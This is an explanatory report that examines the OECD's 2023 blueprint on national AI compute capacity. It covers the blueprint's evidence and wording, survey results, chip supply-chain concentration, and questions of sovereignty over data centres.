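# What the OECD's 2023 blueprint found about computing power in national AI strategies

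## How the OECD came to ask how much computing power countries have, 2017 to 2022

In 2023, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body in Paris that advises governments on economic policy, published *A blueprint for building national compute capacity for artificial intelligence*. The report concluded that no country had sufficient data on its computing power for AI or a targeted plan for it. Many governments had published AI strategies without fully assessing whether they had the hardware and software to carry them out.

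### Strategies and the machines they depend on

A national AI strategy is a government's published statement of its goals for AI and how it plans to reach them. Canada published what most people regard as the first in 2017, and China and Finland followed within the year. Faveri and Bhasin (2026), in *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, count 49 countries with a strategy by the end of 2020, 68 by the end of 2022 and 95 by the end of 2025. Other counts for the early years are higher, probably because they define a strategy more loosely. Karine Perset, who ran the OECD's AI Policy Observatory, told the technology news site VentureBeat in January 2021 that about 80 countries had something like a strategy. The early strategies dealt mainly with research funding, the supply of skilled people and ethical commitments.

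"Compute" means computing resources. The OECD defines AI compute as one or more stacks of hardware and software that support specialised AI workloads efficiently. A stack combines processors, memory, storage, network links and the software that runs on them. Efficiency is central to the definition because an ordinary processor can also train a neural network, but it is much slower and uses more energy than a graphics processing unit (GPU), which makes many calculations at the same time. General-purpose compute is not built specifically for AI, and includes the machines on which scientists run their models. The two are hard to separate in practice because one data centre can do both kinds of work. Even at Google, machine learning accounted for less than 15 per cent of energy use from 2019 to 2021, so a government that counted every data centre as AI compute could badly overstate what it had.

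Machine learning, the method behind most current AI, needs this equipment at two stages. Training builds a model from data by adjusting its internal numbers over many cycles until the results are good enough. Inference is the use of the finished model, as when a phone's assistant answers a question. One training run takes much more computation than one answer, and developers usually do it on large central machines. But because people use a model repeatedly after developers have trained it a few times, inference typically takes more compute in total over a system's life. A country that doesn't want to build large models therefore still needs access to compute.

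The OECD cannot oblige any government to measure its compute or buy more. It collects statistics, compares countries and publishes advice. Even its formal recommendations, such as the AI Principles that more than 40 countries agreed to in May 2019, are not legally binding. The OECD therefore writes that policymakers "could systematically take stock" of the compute they have.

### From a concept note to an expert group

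The mandate came from those Principles, in which governments undertook to foster access to digital infrastructure for AI and instructed the OECD's Committee on Digital Economy Policy to develop ways of measuring AI for policy purposes. In October 2020 the OECD proposed a task force on computing power in a short concept note, *ONE AI Compute Task Force* (2020). ONE AI is the OECD's network of experts on AI. The OECD argued that policy circles had paid a lot of attention to data and algorithms but comparatively little to computing power. It planned to invite bodies in charge of public computing, such as the US National Science Foundation, along with chip makers, cloud companies, server manufacturers, consultancies and academics. Keith Strier, a vice president at the chip company NVIDIA, had already expressed interest in being co-chair.

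In January 2021, VentureBeat reported that Strier would lead a group of up to 30 people, which planned to produce a first framework that autumn and then collect data. Perset said member countries had nothing to help them assess how much compute they had and needed, so some were making "large but not necessarily well-informed investments". Jack Clark, a former policy director at OpenAI who joined the group and later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, compared compute with electricity and oil, saying it would be difficult to make policy on either if nobody measured it.

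In *OECD AI Compute Taskforce*, a note he wrote as chair, Strier set out three questions that a government should be able to answer: how much AI compute the country has, how that compares with other countries, and whether it is enough to support the country's AI goals.

They require different data. The first calls for an inventory, and Strier weighed several ways of making one: adding up the performance of individual machines, counting machines by class, or combining several inputs in an index. The second needs only figures that can be compared across countries, and rough ones were available. For instance, Brookings' *How countries are leveraging computing power to achieve their national artificial intelligence strategies* ranked countries on the number and speed of their supercomputers, combined with research papers, patents and investment, and put the United States and China well ahead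 of everyone else. Such a ranking doesn't measure how much AI compute a country has, since supercomputers do plenty of other work. But because rough comparisons like this existed, the OECD's finding goes too far without the word "sufficient". The OECD's web page for the blueprint states the finding both with and without that word.

"Is it enough?" is the hard question, because it can't be answered by measurement. The answer depends on what the country wants to do. Strier's list of possible purposes included carrying out national AI plans, attracting start-ups and responding faster to natural disasters. Capacity that is ample for one of these could be inadequate for another. A government also has to choose between one very large machine and many smaller ones that more people can use.

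The group planned to count the data centres and supercomputers of government agencies first, then AI clouds that governments own. According to VentureBeat, it would leave out military use, edge devices (phones, cameras, vehicles and other equipment outside data centres) and the public cloud, which is computing that companies such as Amazon and Microsoft rent to customers. Strier wanted to set edge devices aside, at least at first, because nobody could practically measure trillions of them, though he also cited a prediction that 80 per cent of the world's AI compute would move to them within a few years. He was less definite than VentureBeat about excluding the public cloud. He wrote that a borderless service is difficult to assign to a country, but that the OECD might still record which governments had partnerships with cloud companies or planned to run AI work there. Saudi Aramco, the state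 oil company, had just made a deal with Google Cloud that could bring AI services to Saudi businesses, and the task force would have to decide whether to count it.

These were big omissions. A start-up that rented all its computing from Amazon would have added nothing to its country's total. The blueprint later defined AI compute to include both cloud and edge, and the measure on the OECD's *AI Compute* page is now based on a count of the places where large cloud companies operate.

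The task force became the OECD.AI Expert Group on AI Compute and Climate. The OECD dates the group's creation to late 2020, and the group met online every three to four weeks from April 2021. Its name has kept changing. The OECD now refers to an Expert Group on AI Compute, a member profile on its site lists "AI Compute, Efficiency and Resilience", and the page *AI Compute and the Environment* uses the older name. All three names appear to refer to the same body.

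### Forty plans and 269 words

*Computing to win*, published by the Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington, on 29 April 2021, gave numbers to support the diagnosis in the same month as the group's first meetings. Strier, the group's chair, wrote it with Saurabh Mishra, an economist who had worked at Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI. They put the number of national AI strategies from June 2017 to December 2020 at more than sixty and surveyed forty. The average strategy ran to 23,202 words over sixty-five pages. Its section on AI compute took up 269 words, which is 1.2 per cent of the total, or roughly three quarters of a page.

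France, Norway, India and Singapore were the exceptions. Mishra and Strier found the AI infrastructure sections of these countries' strategies particularly comprehensive, and some made detailed recommendations on requirements, performance and system size.

The typical plan may have had even less on compute than the average of 269 words suggests, because a few long discussions could raise that average. Forty plans at 269 words each make 10,760 words in all. If the four exceptions had 1,500 words each, a figure chosen only for illustration, they would account for 6,000 of those words, and the other thirty-six plans would average about 132.

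Nobody else can check this result, because Mishra and Strier did not list the forty plans in their article, explain how they chose them, or state what counted as a section on AI compute. It is unclear, for example, whether they would count a passage on supercomputers under "research policy" or a paragraph on cloud services for ministries. Since the total is only 269 words, a slightly broader rule could double the share. Singh, Shehu and colleagues (2023) documented a comparable exercise more carefully in *2023 Global Artificial Intelligence Infrastructures Report*. They analysed the plans of 54 countries with a statistical technique that groups words that tend to occur together into topics and estimates how much of each document belongs to each topic, and they explained how they chose the number of topics.

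A topic's share of the words in a strategy is evidence of how much attention it received, but poor evidence of money or machines, because one sentence with a budget in it can matter more than a chapter, and because governments often plan their supercomputers in other documents. Mishra and Strier pointed out that the United States, Europe, China and Japan were investing heavily in exascale machines, which perform a billion billion calculations a second. They overstated their finding when they wrote that the remaining 98.8 per cent of the text "focuses on vision". By their own account the plans dealt with education, AI in public services and the transformation of older industries, and some of that is surely practical. Still, it would be very hard to fit an inventory, a forecast of demand and a spending plan into 269 words, so if the count is anywhere near right, most of these strategies cannot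 have contained all three.

### The three headings

In their article, Mishra and Strier also urged every government to write a national AI compute plan with sections on capacity, effectiveness and resilience. The OECD organised its blueprint under the same headings.

| Heading | Mishra and Strier, 2021 | The blueprint, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | The whole range from public and government-controlled clouds to data centres, workstations and small clusters at the edge | Availability and use: how much AI compute a country has and needs, now and in future |
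| Effectiveness | Science and technology education, retraining, hackathons, open-data policies | People, policy, innovation and access: whether a country can make good use of its machines |
| Resilience | A continuity plan, possibly a strategic reserve, and attention to carbon emissions | Security, sovereignty and sustainability: where the machines are, who owns them, where the parts come from, and what they cost the environment |

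The OECD included effectiveness because hardware can sit idle. A government may pay for a state-of-the-art machine but lack engineers who can configure it, or the researchers who need it may be unable to afford the fees. In that case, more spending on capacity would do little good. The OECD's main addition was a series of practical questions under each heading for officials to work through, such as whether the electricity grid can support the planned machines.

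The Expert Group interviewed more than 25 experts and ran a survey in March and April 2022. About a year earlier, an article published under the name of the group's chair had set out the "blind spot", the three questions and the three headings. Policy work often develops this way, and the diagnosis may be correct, but the agreement between the article and the blueprint is weaker evidence because they are not independent.

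### A chip seller as chair

NVIDIA sells the GPUs that run much of the world's AI. According to an OECD speaker biography (*Keith Strier*), Strier's responsibilities at NVIDIA while he co-chaired the Expert Group included its commercial business with foreign governments, so the governments he was advising to measure their shortage of compute were also his potential customers.

Robert Dale, a language technologist in Sydney, has made a similar objection about NVIDIA. In June 2025 the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang, criticised Britain for lacking AI infrastructure of its own. Dale (2025), in *Sovereign AI in 2025*, called the criticism "somewhat self-serving", since whatever Britain built would consist largely of NVIDIA's chips. Dale was writing about a speech, but his reasoning also applies to the OECD. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) treats the company's campaign for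 "sovereign AI" partly as a means of influencing governments to open up their land and resources.

Several facts count against this. Strier co-chaired the group at different times with three British officials, with Clark, and with Satoshi Matsuoka, the director of Japan's RIKEN supercomputing centre. Seoul Speakers, a speakers' bureau, credits Strier with leading the blueprint's development, but the OECD says Celine Caira, a member of its staff, led the drafting, with a contribution from Lennart Heim of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. The OECD's list of the group's chairs, members and observers in February 2023 has 61 people, two of whom worked for NVIDIA. Twenty-five are listed under one of 14 countries, 16 under business, 12 under academia and civil society, and 8 under the OECD itself. The Committee on Digital Economy Policy approved the text on 23 December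 2022. The advice also goes beyond buying supercomputers. The OECD tells governments to consider partnerships with commercial cloud providers, and adds that a data-science laptop can be a powerful tool for students and junior researchers.

Besides the two from NVIDIA, the business members included people from Intel, IBM, Lenovo, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, Atos, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, so more than half worked for companies that sell computing in some form. These companies compete with one another, but all of them gain when governments decide they need more, so their presence is weak evidence that sellers' interests didn't shape the blueprint. The advice on clouds and laptops is weak evidence too, because NVIDIA supplies chips for both. The committee's approval is stronger evidence, because governments had little reason to endorse an unflattering account of their own planning if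 they thought it false. It is even more reassuring that the blueprint sets no target for any country's compute and leaves each government to decide whether it has enough. A seller's interest would distort that decision much more than the claim that governments had no inventory, which outsiders can check.

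## What the 2023 review found, and in which countries

The OECD worded its main finding more strongly in some places than in others. On its web page of 28 February 2023, it wrote that "no country today has data on, or a targeted plan for," national AI compute capacity. In the version of 12 June 2023, it wrote "sufficient data" instead of "data", a weaker claim that allows for figures that exist but aren't good enough.

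The body of the June document is more cautious. The OECD writes in the summary that "many" countries produced AI strategies without fully assessing whether they had enough compute, and in the chapter on national initiatives that "few" national AI plans have targeted initiatives for assessing compute capacity and needs. In the gap analysis, it writes that national initiatives lack detailed measures of AI compute and focus on general-purpose compute. The French abstract leaves out the "no country" claim that English readers got, and in its place the OECD writes more mildly that countries often fail to determine whether they have enough.

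The OECD's evidence supports saying that "many" countries lacked a good inventory of computing power and a plan, or that "few" had both, but it could not establish that "no country" did. A single country with both would disprove "no country", while "many" would still be true if a dozen countries had both. "Few" even suggests that some did.

### A database that governments filled in themselves

Besides its expert interviews and survey, the OECD drew on public data, academic papers and eight meetings of the Expert Group between April 2021 and April 2022. It relied on its own database of AI policies for information on what governments had done. The database held over 800 initiatives from more than 69 countries and territories and the European Union, but the OECD added a category for computing and research infrastructure only in 2021.

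The OECD does not explain how it reached its finding from this material. It does not list the strategies its staff read or provide a scoring scheme, so it is unclear what a strategy had to contain to count as a targeted plan. It proposes counting how often national plans mention AI compute initiatives, but only in a list of possible indicators still under discussion. Readers can't tell whether the "no country" finding came from a close reading of several dozen strategies or from the general impression of people who knew the field.

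Susan Aaronson, a professor at George Washington University, examined the same database in August 2022 for *Building Trust in AI* (2023), published by the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank. She found 814 entries from 61 countries and the European Union, of which 30 were blank and four were duplicates (Argentina's national AI plan, Germany's AI research centres and two Australian programmes). Of the remaining 780 entries, she classified 174 as strategies and 79 as platforms or infrastructure.

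The blanks and duplicates make up about 4 per cent of the entries and matter little, since a duplicate wouldn't cause a reviewer to miss a plan. Omissions are more serious, and they can happen because national contact points supply the information. OECD staff told Aaronson that these officials may not know what every agency in their government is doing, and some report everything while others report much less. If a science ministry had written a plan for AI compute and the contact point in another ministry had never entered it, a reviewer using the database would have concluded that the country had no plan. Aaronson also found entries that were inaccurate or out of date.

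The Expert Group could have caught some of these omissions, since the members listed under 14 countries would probably have objected if their own governments already had what the OECD said was missing. Most countries in the database, however, had no such member. The OECD has since replaced the database, which makes it harder to repeat the review on the entries as they stood in 2022.

### What 118 respondents reported

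The Expert Group aimed its survey of March and April 2022 at people who knew something about AI compute. The OECD reports 118 "complete responses" in its main text but writes in its chart notes that these respondents "partially or fully completed" the survey. The number of answers varied a lot between questions.

| Question | Answers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Does your organisation measure how much AI compute it has? | 78 | 27% yes, 22% somewhat but not regularly, 31% no, 20% did not know |
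| Does it have trouble getting enough AI compute? | 77 | 52% yes, 30% no, 18% did not know |
| What are the main barriers to access? | 108 | Cost 44%, expertise 20%, availability 13%, suitability 5% |

The gap between organisations that measured their compute and those that didn't is only three answers, since 27 per cent of 78 is 21 people and 31 per cent is 24. Almost half measured it at least occasionally. At least 31 people answered the question about barriers but not the one about trouble getting compute, so some of those who named cost may have had all the compute they wanted. Still, cost was named more than twice as often as any other barrier, and a few missing answers are unlikely to change that.

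Of the respondents, 37 per cent worked in the private sector, 30 per cent in universities and 20 per cent in government. Nearly two thirds belonged to organisations with more than 250 people. By location, 24 per cent were from the United States, 18 per cent from the European Union, 14 per cent (about 17 people) from Canada, 5 per cent (about six) from Asia, 2 per cent from Africa and 2 per cent (about two) from the United Kingdom.

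The survey asked about organisations, so even a much larger and better balanced sample could not have shown whether governments know their countries' total computing power. A government could know the total even if many companies kept no record of their own use, or not know it even if they all did. The survey is more useful as a warning about building a national inventory from organisations' own figures. Almost a third of respondents had no metrics in place, so a statistical office that asked for figures would probably get many blanks.

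### From science supercomputers to plans on paper

Most of the initiatives the OECD describes are national supercomputing programmes for science that also take AI work. France created GENCI, its national supercomputing body, in 2007 to serve researchers and industry, mainly with simulation and data processing. Spain's centre in Barcelona dates from 2004 and expected a machine just short of exascale in 2023. Germany wanted to bring its Gauss Centre to exascale. Chile's national laboratory serves scientists, with an emphasis on industrial uses, and Thailand opened a national centre in a science park in 2019. Slovenia runs a network of clusters for universities and industry, and recognises supercomputing as key in its AI strategy for 2020 to 2025.

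AI researchers can use these machines, but the OECD doesn't report what share of their time goes to AI in any of these countries, or whether that share is enough. Korea came closer to having a plan. Its ten-year strategy from May 2021 aimed to catch up with the leading countries, move to exascale and increase domestic demand, but it covered high-performance computing in general.

Fewer countries had facilities built or reserved for AI. Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology runs the AI Bridging Cloud Infrastructure, which companies, universities and government use for joint research. Canada's AI strategy, launched in 2017 and renewed in 2021, supports the purchase of computing capacity dedicated to AI researchers. In the United States, NASA was adding parts designed for machine learning to its Pleiades supercomputer. Readers can't check the sources for the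 Japanese and NASA entries, because each has the error message "Invalid source specified" where the reference should be. These errors appear in the June document, which replaced one from April. They are small, but they affect two of the entries most useful for judging whether any country had planned for AI in particular.

European countries also pooled their resources. The European Union set up the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking in 2018 to share supercomputers among its members and partners, with a budget of 7 billion euros for 2021 to 2027. Gaia-X, which France and Germany launched in 2019, is mainly a framework for exchanging data and accessing cloud services, and the OECD doesn't attribute any machines to it. Sharing makes it harder to measure each country's computing capacity. If a Slovenian researcher trains a model on a European machine in Spain, a statistician could count the capacity as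 Spain's, as Slovenia's or as belonging to all the countries that paid for it. The OECD acknowledges this problem but doesn't resolve it.

Other entries describe computing resources that did not yet exist. Colombia was setting up a supercomputing network for public bodies and companies. Serbia had announced a national AI platform with a supercomputer, and India was developing a web portal with cloud computing for AI. A 2020 US law provided for a National AI Research Resource to give researchers across the country computing power and data, but it was still "forthcoming". The chapter describes only Canada and Britain as having set out to establish how much computing power they needed.

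### Scaling up and scaling out

The OECD describes a choice between "scaling up" and "scaling out" computing power. Scaling up means using a few large systems to train the biggest models, in fields such as language processing, precision medicine or self-driving vehicles. Scaling out means using a larger number of smaller systems for teaching, workforce training and ordinary research, where access matters more than breakthroughs.

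A country that can afford 1,000 GPUs could put them in one cluster and train a model that needs all of them working together. If it instead gave 20 each to fifty universities, far more students and researchers could use them, but no single university could train that model. So you can't tell from a national total alone what a country can do with its machines.

The OECD gives Thailand and Indonesia as examples of scaling out, saying that universities there have installed several smaller AI clusters with government support. It cites no source and doesn't say how many clusters there were or how large. Its own entry for Thailand describes only the single national centre, and Indonesia is missing both from its country cases and from the 62 governments that CIGI found in the database. The claim may well be correct, since someone in the Expert Group could have known the region, but the OECD gives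 readers no way to check it.

### Why counts of machines mislead

The OECD used the November 2022 edition of the Top500, a twice-yearly list of the world's fastest supercomputers, as a rough proxy for national computing capacity. The list ranks machines by how fast they solve a set of linear equations, a test called Linpack. Small university clusters wouldn't appear on it.

| | Machines | Share of machines | Share of total performance |
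|---|---|---|---|
| China | 162 | 32% | 11% |
| United States | 127 | 25% | 44% |
| Japan | 31 | 6% | 13% |

China had the most machines on the list, but the United States had four times as much total computing performance. Japan also outperformed China, with less than a fifth as many machines. The average American machine was about five times as fast as the average Chinese one. Much of this gap came from Frontier, a computer the US Department of Energy launched in 2022. It reached 1,102 petaflops (a petaflop is a million billion calculations a second), roughly half of the American total. Brookings combined the number and speed of machines into one factor, so its ranking couldn't show when a country led on one but not the other.

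Total performance is the better measure, but it doesn't measure AI compute either. Owners submit their machines voluntarily, and the list doesn't separate AI work from the rest. Adding up scores is also misleading, because one job can't run across several supercomputers, so ten machines that together match Frontier's score can't run every job Frontier can. Strier had warned that common benchmarks define performance under very strict conditions and may not apply to all of a country's AI systems.

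Any inventory would also have to separate AI compute from general-purpose compute. A large cloud company, which asked the OECD not to name it, estimated that its business customers spend 7 to 10 per cent of their computing budgets on AI. About 40 per cent of that AI spending goes to platforms that run on ordinary processors rather than GPUs or other accelerators. If other providers' customers behave similarly, a government that counted all cloud computing as AI compute would overstate the total at least tenfold, while one that counted only GPUs and similar chips would miss about two fifths of AI spending. The estimate covers only one company's customers, so it can't be applied to any particular country.

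The OECD reports that nobody had defined a single unit covering all AI compute. Lehdonvirta, Wu and colleagues, in *Measuring domestic public cloud compute availability for artificial intelligence*, later narrowed the problem by counting cloud regions that host hardware designed for AI. Before 2023, governments had no such standard. Critics are right that governments measured general-purpose compute instead, but the criticism is a little harsh because experts were still trying to define a measure of AI compute.

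### Testing "no country"

Mishra and Strier's Atlantic Council article names France, Norway, India and Singapore as exceptions, but the OECD does not single them out. Its country cases leave out Norway and Singapore, and mention France only for its science supercomputers and India only for its web portal. This is odd, because Strier co-chaired the Expert Group and two of its members came from Singapore's digital development authority. A detailed chapter in a strategy may lack a budget or a timetable, so all four countries might still have failed the OECD's test, but the OECD should have explained why.

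India comes closest to refuting the claim about plans. NITI Aayog's *AIRAWAT* (2020), a paper from the Indian government's think tank, is about cloud computing built specifically for AI. According to IndiaAI, the government's AI portal, India's existing supercomputers served meteorology and scientific research and were insufficient for machine learning. The OECD found that many strategies lacked this kind of assessment of whether a country has enough compute for AI. But the paper was a proposal. *NITI Aayog plans cloud platform for next-gen tech* (2020), published on the government site IndBiz, describes the think tank as urging the government to build the system. The project later began as a 200-petaflop proof of concept, according to Digital India's *POC for AI Research Analytics and Knowledge Dissemination (AIRAWAT)*.

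Canada's first national assessment of digital research infrastructure needs, launched in 2020, covered what researchers would need in future but wasn't specific to AI. Britain's 2022 review was closer to what the OECD wanted, because it examined the compute, data and skills needed to develop and use AI. It was also very recent, and the OECD says it "will inform" British strategy. Both reviews covered research infrastructure, whereas the OECD defines national AI compute capacity as all the resources a country can use for AI, including those of private companies.

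"No country has data" was too strong, because two governments were already gathering information on their needs. "No country has sufficient data" is probably true, but it is very hard to refute, because the OECD sets no threshold for "sufficient" and a critic could find a gap in almost any inventory. The claim about plans can be tested more fairly, because the OECD says a national AI compute plan should answer Strier's three questions about what a country has, what it needs and how it compares. None of the initiatives in the OECD's country cases, as it describes them, answered all three for AI compute. This finding applies only to the countries the OECD wrote about.

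## The gaps in skills, supply chains and sovereignty

Even a government that knew exactly how many machines it had could lack the people to run them, the parts to replace them or the legal power to control them. The OECD's gap analysis has separate headings for skills and supply chains, and covers domestic ownership in two sentences.

### Workers nobody can count

The OECD's heading on effectiveness reflects the risk that machines will sit idle for lack of engineers, but the OECD gives no example of this happening. The share of a cluster's capacity in use for AI would show whether machines are idle, but it appears only on the OECD's list of indicators under discussion. The OECD has better evidence that governments can't count these workers.

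Statistical offices classify jobs using the International Standard Classification of Occupations, whose current version (ISCO-08) dates from 2008. Neither it nor many national classifications separate specialists in AI compute from people who develop software or make and maintain computer equipment. Job titles help little, because an advertisement for a "data scientist", "machine learning specialist" or "data engineer" may ask for someone who can tune a training run to particular hardware. A government therefore can't look up how many of these specialists its country has, or compare the number with other countries'.

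In its 2022 survey, the Expert Group asked how many full-time-equivalent staff organisations had for managing and using AI computing resources. Of the 85 respondents who answered, 12 per cent had none, around 16 per cent didn't know, and over 10 per cent had 250 or more. The OECD cites these answers as evidence that AI compute requires specialised skills. But the number of staff an organisation has doesn't show whether it has enough, and "managing and using" covers two kinds of work. A company with 300 data scientists and only one engineer to run the cluster would be in the top group. A fifth of respondents named expertise as a barrier to access, which is better evidence of a shortage.

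The OECD gives few country examples on skills. The clearest is a virtual school that the European Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations launched in 2021 to teach students and researchers to design and program high-performance computers. Thailand's supercomputing centre hosted it. The OECD doesn't report how many people the school trained.

Statisticians were still proposing ways to update ISCO-08 for AI in May 2026. To work around the classification, the OECD used online job advertisements in *The supply, demand and characteristics of the AI workforce across OECD countries* to estimate the share of demand in each occupation that was for AI skills. It then multiplied that share by the number of people in the occupation, taken from labour force surveys. For example, if 5 per cent of advertisements for software developers asked for AI skills and a country had 200,000 developers,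 the estimate would be 10,000 AI workers.

This counts people who could develop and maintain AI systems but leaves out many who run the machines. A statistical office could search the same advertisements for skills in running clusters. But it would have to assume that current staff have the same mix of skills that employers advertise for, which is doubtful in a field that changes this fast.

Data centre operators report that hiring is getting harder. In the Uptime Institute's *Global Data Center Survey 2026* (2026), more than half of respondents had difficulty finding qualified candidates. Denise Dubie reports on the trade site Network World that the figure was 46 per cent the year before, and that 28 per cent had lost staff to competing operators. Another Uptime Institute survey (2025), of more than 800 operators, put the 2025 figure at nearly two thirds, but it included trouble keeping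 staff as well as finding them, so it doesn't mean that hiring became easier in 2026.

These surveys cover data centres of every kind. The hardest posts to fill were for electrical specialists and junior operations staff, whereas the OECD had written mainly about engineers and people with experience of specialised AI hardware. A country that trained only those could still have too few electricians to run its data centres.

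### From minerals to server racks

The blueprint divides the AI compute supply chain into raw material extraction, the manufacture of chips and other hardware, transport, and the assembly of the hardware into usable systems. The OECD found that governments needed to map this chain before they could plan for a shortage. It warned that chip production was highly concentrated, but the only supply chain indicators it proposed were "qualitative insights" into the risks.

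Its country examples are all programmes to make chips:

| | Programme | Money |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | A strategy from 2020 to develop AI chips across several ministries | USD 1 billion |
| Spain | A plan covering chips from design to manufacture | More than EUR 12 billion |
| United States | The CHIPS for America Act, for manufacturing, supply chains and research | USD 52 billion |
| European Union | The European Chips Act | More than EUR 15 billion, public and private |

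Korea was also planning K-Cloud, a cloud data centre that would run on Korean chips. The OECD doesn't describe any of these programmes as including a study of which foreign suppliers the country depends on. Without such a study, a government can spend billions on a factory and not know whether it removes the country's most serious dependence, because chipmaking has many stages and a new plant usually covers only one or two.

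*Competition in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), a background paper for the OECD's competition committee, supplies much of the detail missing from the blueprint. Engineers design a chip with specialised software, and a factory makes it using lithography machines that form its circuit patterns on silicon. Other plants, or increasingly the same manufacturer, cut, package and test the chips. Server makers and data centre operators combine them with memory, networking, power and cooling, and cloud companies rent out the result. At several of these stages, one to three companies have most of the market.

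| Stage | Largest suppliers | Reported global share |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced lithography machines | ASML | Over 80% |
| Manufacture of advanced AI chips | TSMC | Over 80% |
| GPUs for AI | NVIDIA | Over 80% |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Over 60% together |
| Chip design software | Cadence, Synopsys, Siemens | Over 60% together |
| Cloud services | Amazon, Google, Microsoft | Over 60% together |

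The OECD took these shares from other publications and didn't test whether each stage is a separate market in the economic sense. Such a test could change the exact figures, but probably not their order of magnitude. The OECD cites an estimate that TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, has 90 per cent of contracts for the most advanced chips. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only seller of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines needed to make the latest generations of chips.

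Concentration makes a supply chain fragile because other companies can't quickly replace a dominant supplier. If ten companies each made a tenth of the world's advanced chips and one had to stop, the other nine could fill the gap by raising output by about 11 per cent. If one company made 90 per cent and had to stop, the others would have to make ten times as much. They couldn't do that quickly, because a chip factory takes years to build and the tools alone can cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

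The OECD doesn't consider market concentration bad in itself. Companies such as ASML and TSMC spent enormous sums on research, and their high profits partly reward that spending and encourage further invention. The world may have better chips because a few firms won these markets, but that wouldn't help a country whose supplies had stopped. The argument is therefore more useful as advice to competition authorities than as reassurance to a government planning its compute.

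The 2025 paper also shows that one factory can do little to reduce a country's dependence on foreign suppliers. A new plant in Spain that made advanced AI chips would make the country less dependent on TSMC, but the plant would still need lithography machines from ASML. Its customers would still need design software, probably from one of three companies, and high-bandwidth memory from one of three others.

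The paper maps the global supply chain, but not any single country's position in it. To assess its own position, a government would need to know whose chips are in its data centres, how long its operators could last without deliveries and which other suppliers would serve them. In February 2026, Brookings (2026) was still recommending that countries map their dependencies layer by layer, from minerals and energy to models and applications. This is only weak evidence that countries lack such maps, because think tanks sometimes recommend what governments already do.

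### The memory shortage of 2026

Memory chips hold the data that processors work on. AI accelerators use a fast kind called high-bandwidth memory, while phones and ordinary computers use cheaper kinds. The same three companies, two Korean and one American, make most of the world's supply of both kinds, so a surge in AI orders can leave less memory for other devices. That happened in 2026, when demand from AI data centres made memory chips scarce and raised the prices of phones and computers.

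The shortage confirms the OECD's warning about bottlenecks, but demand from AI itself caused it, whereas the OECD's questions for officials focus more on outside shocks such as natural disasters and geopolitical trouble. The OECD's descriptions of the four chip programmes don't mention memory. The blueprint counts phones and laptops as AI compute too, so the rush to equip large data centres is making that part of national capacity more expensive.

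### Whose law applies?

The OECD suggests that a country could consider compute "sovereign" if its own laws govern it, whether the machines are at home or abroad. It treats "domestic" compute separately and says the term's meaning may vary between countries. It leaves governments to decide whether the term covers machines at home that a foreign company or government owns and operates, or machines in another country. It doesn't explain how to classify a machine when the laws of two countries apply to it.

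*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) describes two grounds on which a state can claim authority over a data centre. The territorial principle lets a state regulate what happens within its borders, and the nationality principle lets it regulate its own citizens and companies wherever they are. The United States and China have both used the nationality principle to pass laws requiring their companies to comply with government requests for data, even when the data is in another country.

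Consider a data centre in Germany that belongs to an American company, and a cluster in Norway that belongs to a German one. From Germany's point of view, the results are:

| | American-owned data centre in Germany | German-owned cluster in Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Law that applies because of location | German | Norwegian |
| Law that applies because of ownership | American | German |
| On German soil? | Yes | No |
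| In German ownership? | No | Yes |
| Does German law apply? | Yes | Yes, through the owner |
| Does only German law apply? | No | No |

If the OECD's test requires only that German law apply, Germany can count both. But then the United States can also count the first and Norway the second, so the national totals would add up to more compute than exists. If the test requires that no other country's law apply, Germany can count neither. A statistical office could avoid the problem by recording location and ownership separately and leaving the word "sovereign" out of its tables.

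Legal authority alone doesn't give a government control. Richardson and colleagues point out that whether a government can get data or stop a computation depends on its power to enforce orders, the company's cooperation and agreements with other states. German officials could inspect the data centre in Germany themselves, but would probably need Norway's help to inspect the cluster. They could order the German owner to hand over its data, but the Norwegian authorities would be much better placed to cut off the cluster's electricity.

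In *AI Compute Sovereignty*, researchers at Oxford and Aalto universities ask how much AI compute a country has on its territory, which country's companies own the data centres, and which country's companies supplied the accelerators. By the third measure, very few countries come close to sovereignty. ITPro's news report on the study, *So much for data sovereignty*, describes AI infrastructure as running almost entirely on one chip maker's products. It also mentions a "sovereign" AI cloud that NVIDIA is building with Deutsche Telekom. Having a German partner gives Germany a stronger claim to sovereignty than a purely American cloud would, but the chips still come from an American company.

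### Who runs 775 data centres

Richardson and colleagues tried to measure how often a data centre's location and its operator's nationality differ. They searched for projects in 193 countries and found 775 in 123 of them, all outside the United States. These projects represented about $360 billion of existing and planned investment. The researchers used an AI search tool to find news articles, government announcements and industry reports, then checked the information by hand. Few projects had public chip counts, so they used investment as a rough measure of computing power. They stopped collecting data in the third quarter of 2024.

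| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of investment in AI projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese, including within China | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| Domestic, other than Chinese | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| Other foreign | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% | 25% |

American companies ran fewer than a fifth of the projects but accounted for nearly half of the investment, because their projects were much larger. Richardson and colleagues added the American and Chinese figures to get a total foreign share of about 53 per cent. That is a little too high, since most of the Chinese investment was in China, where a Chinese operator isn't foreign. Chinese-run projects outside China accounted for only 1 per cent of total investment, which lowers the foreign share to about 49 per cent and raises the domestic share to about 15 per cent.

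The projects without a known operator matter more. The domestic share could be as high as about 51 per cent if domestic companies ran all of them, and the American share as high as 84 per cent if American companies did. The method seems to have favoured American companies. The researchers began with a list of well-known operators, ten of them American and only four from outside the United States and China, so they were more likely to miss a small local company. Their search question also asked about partnerships with large companies. Still, foreign firms ran projects that made up at least about half of the investment in this sample, so a government can't assume it controls a data centre just because the data centre is within its borders.

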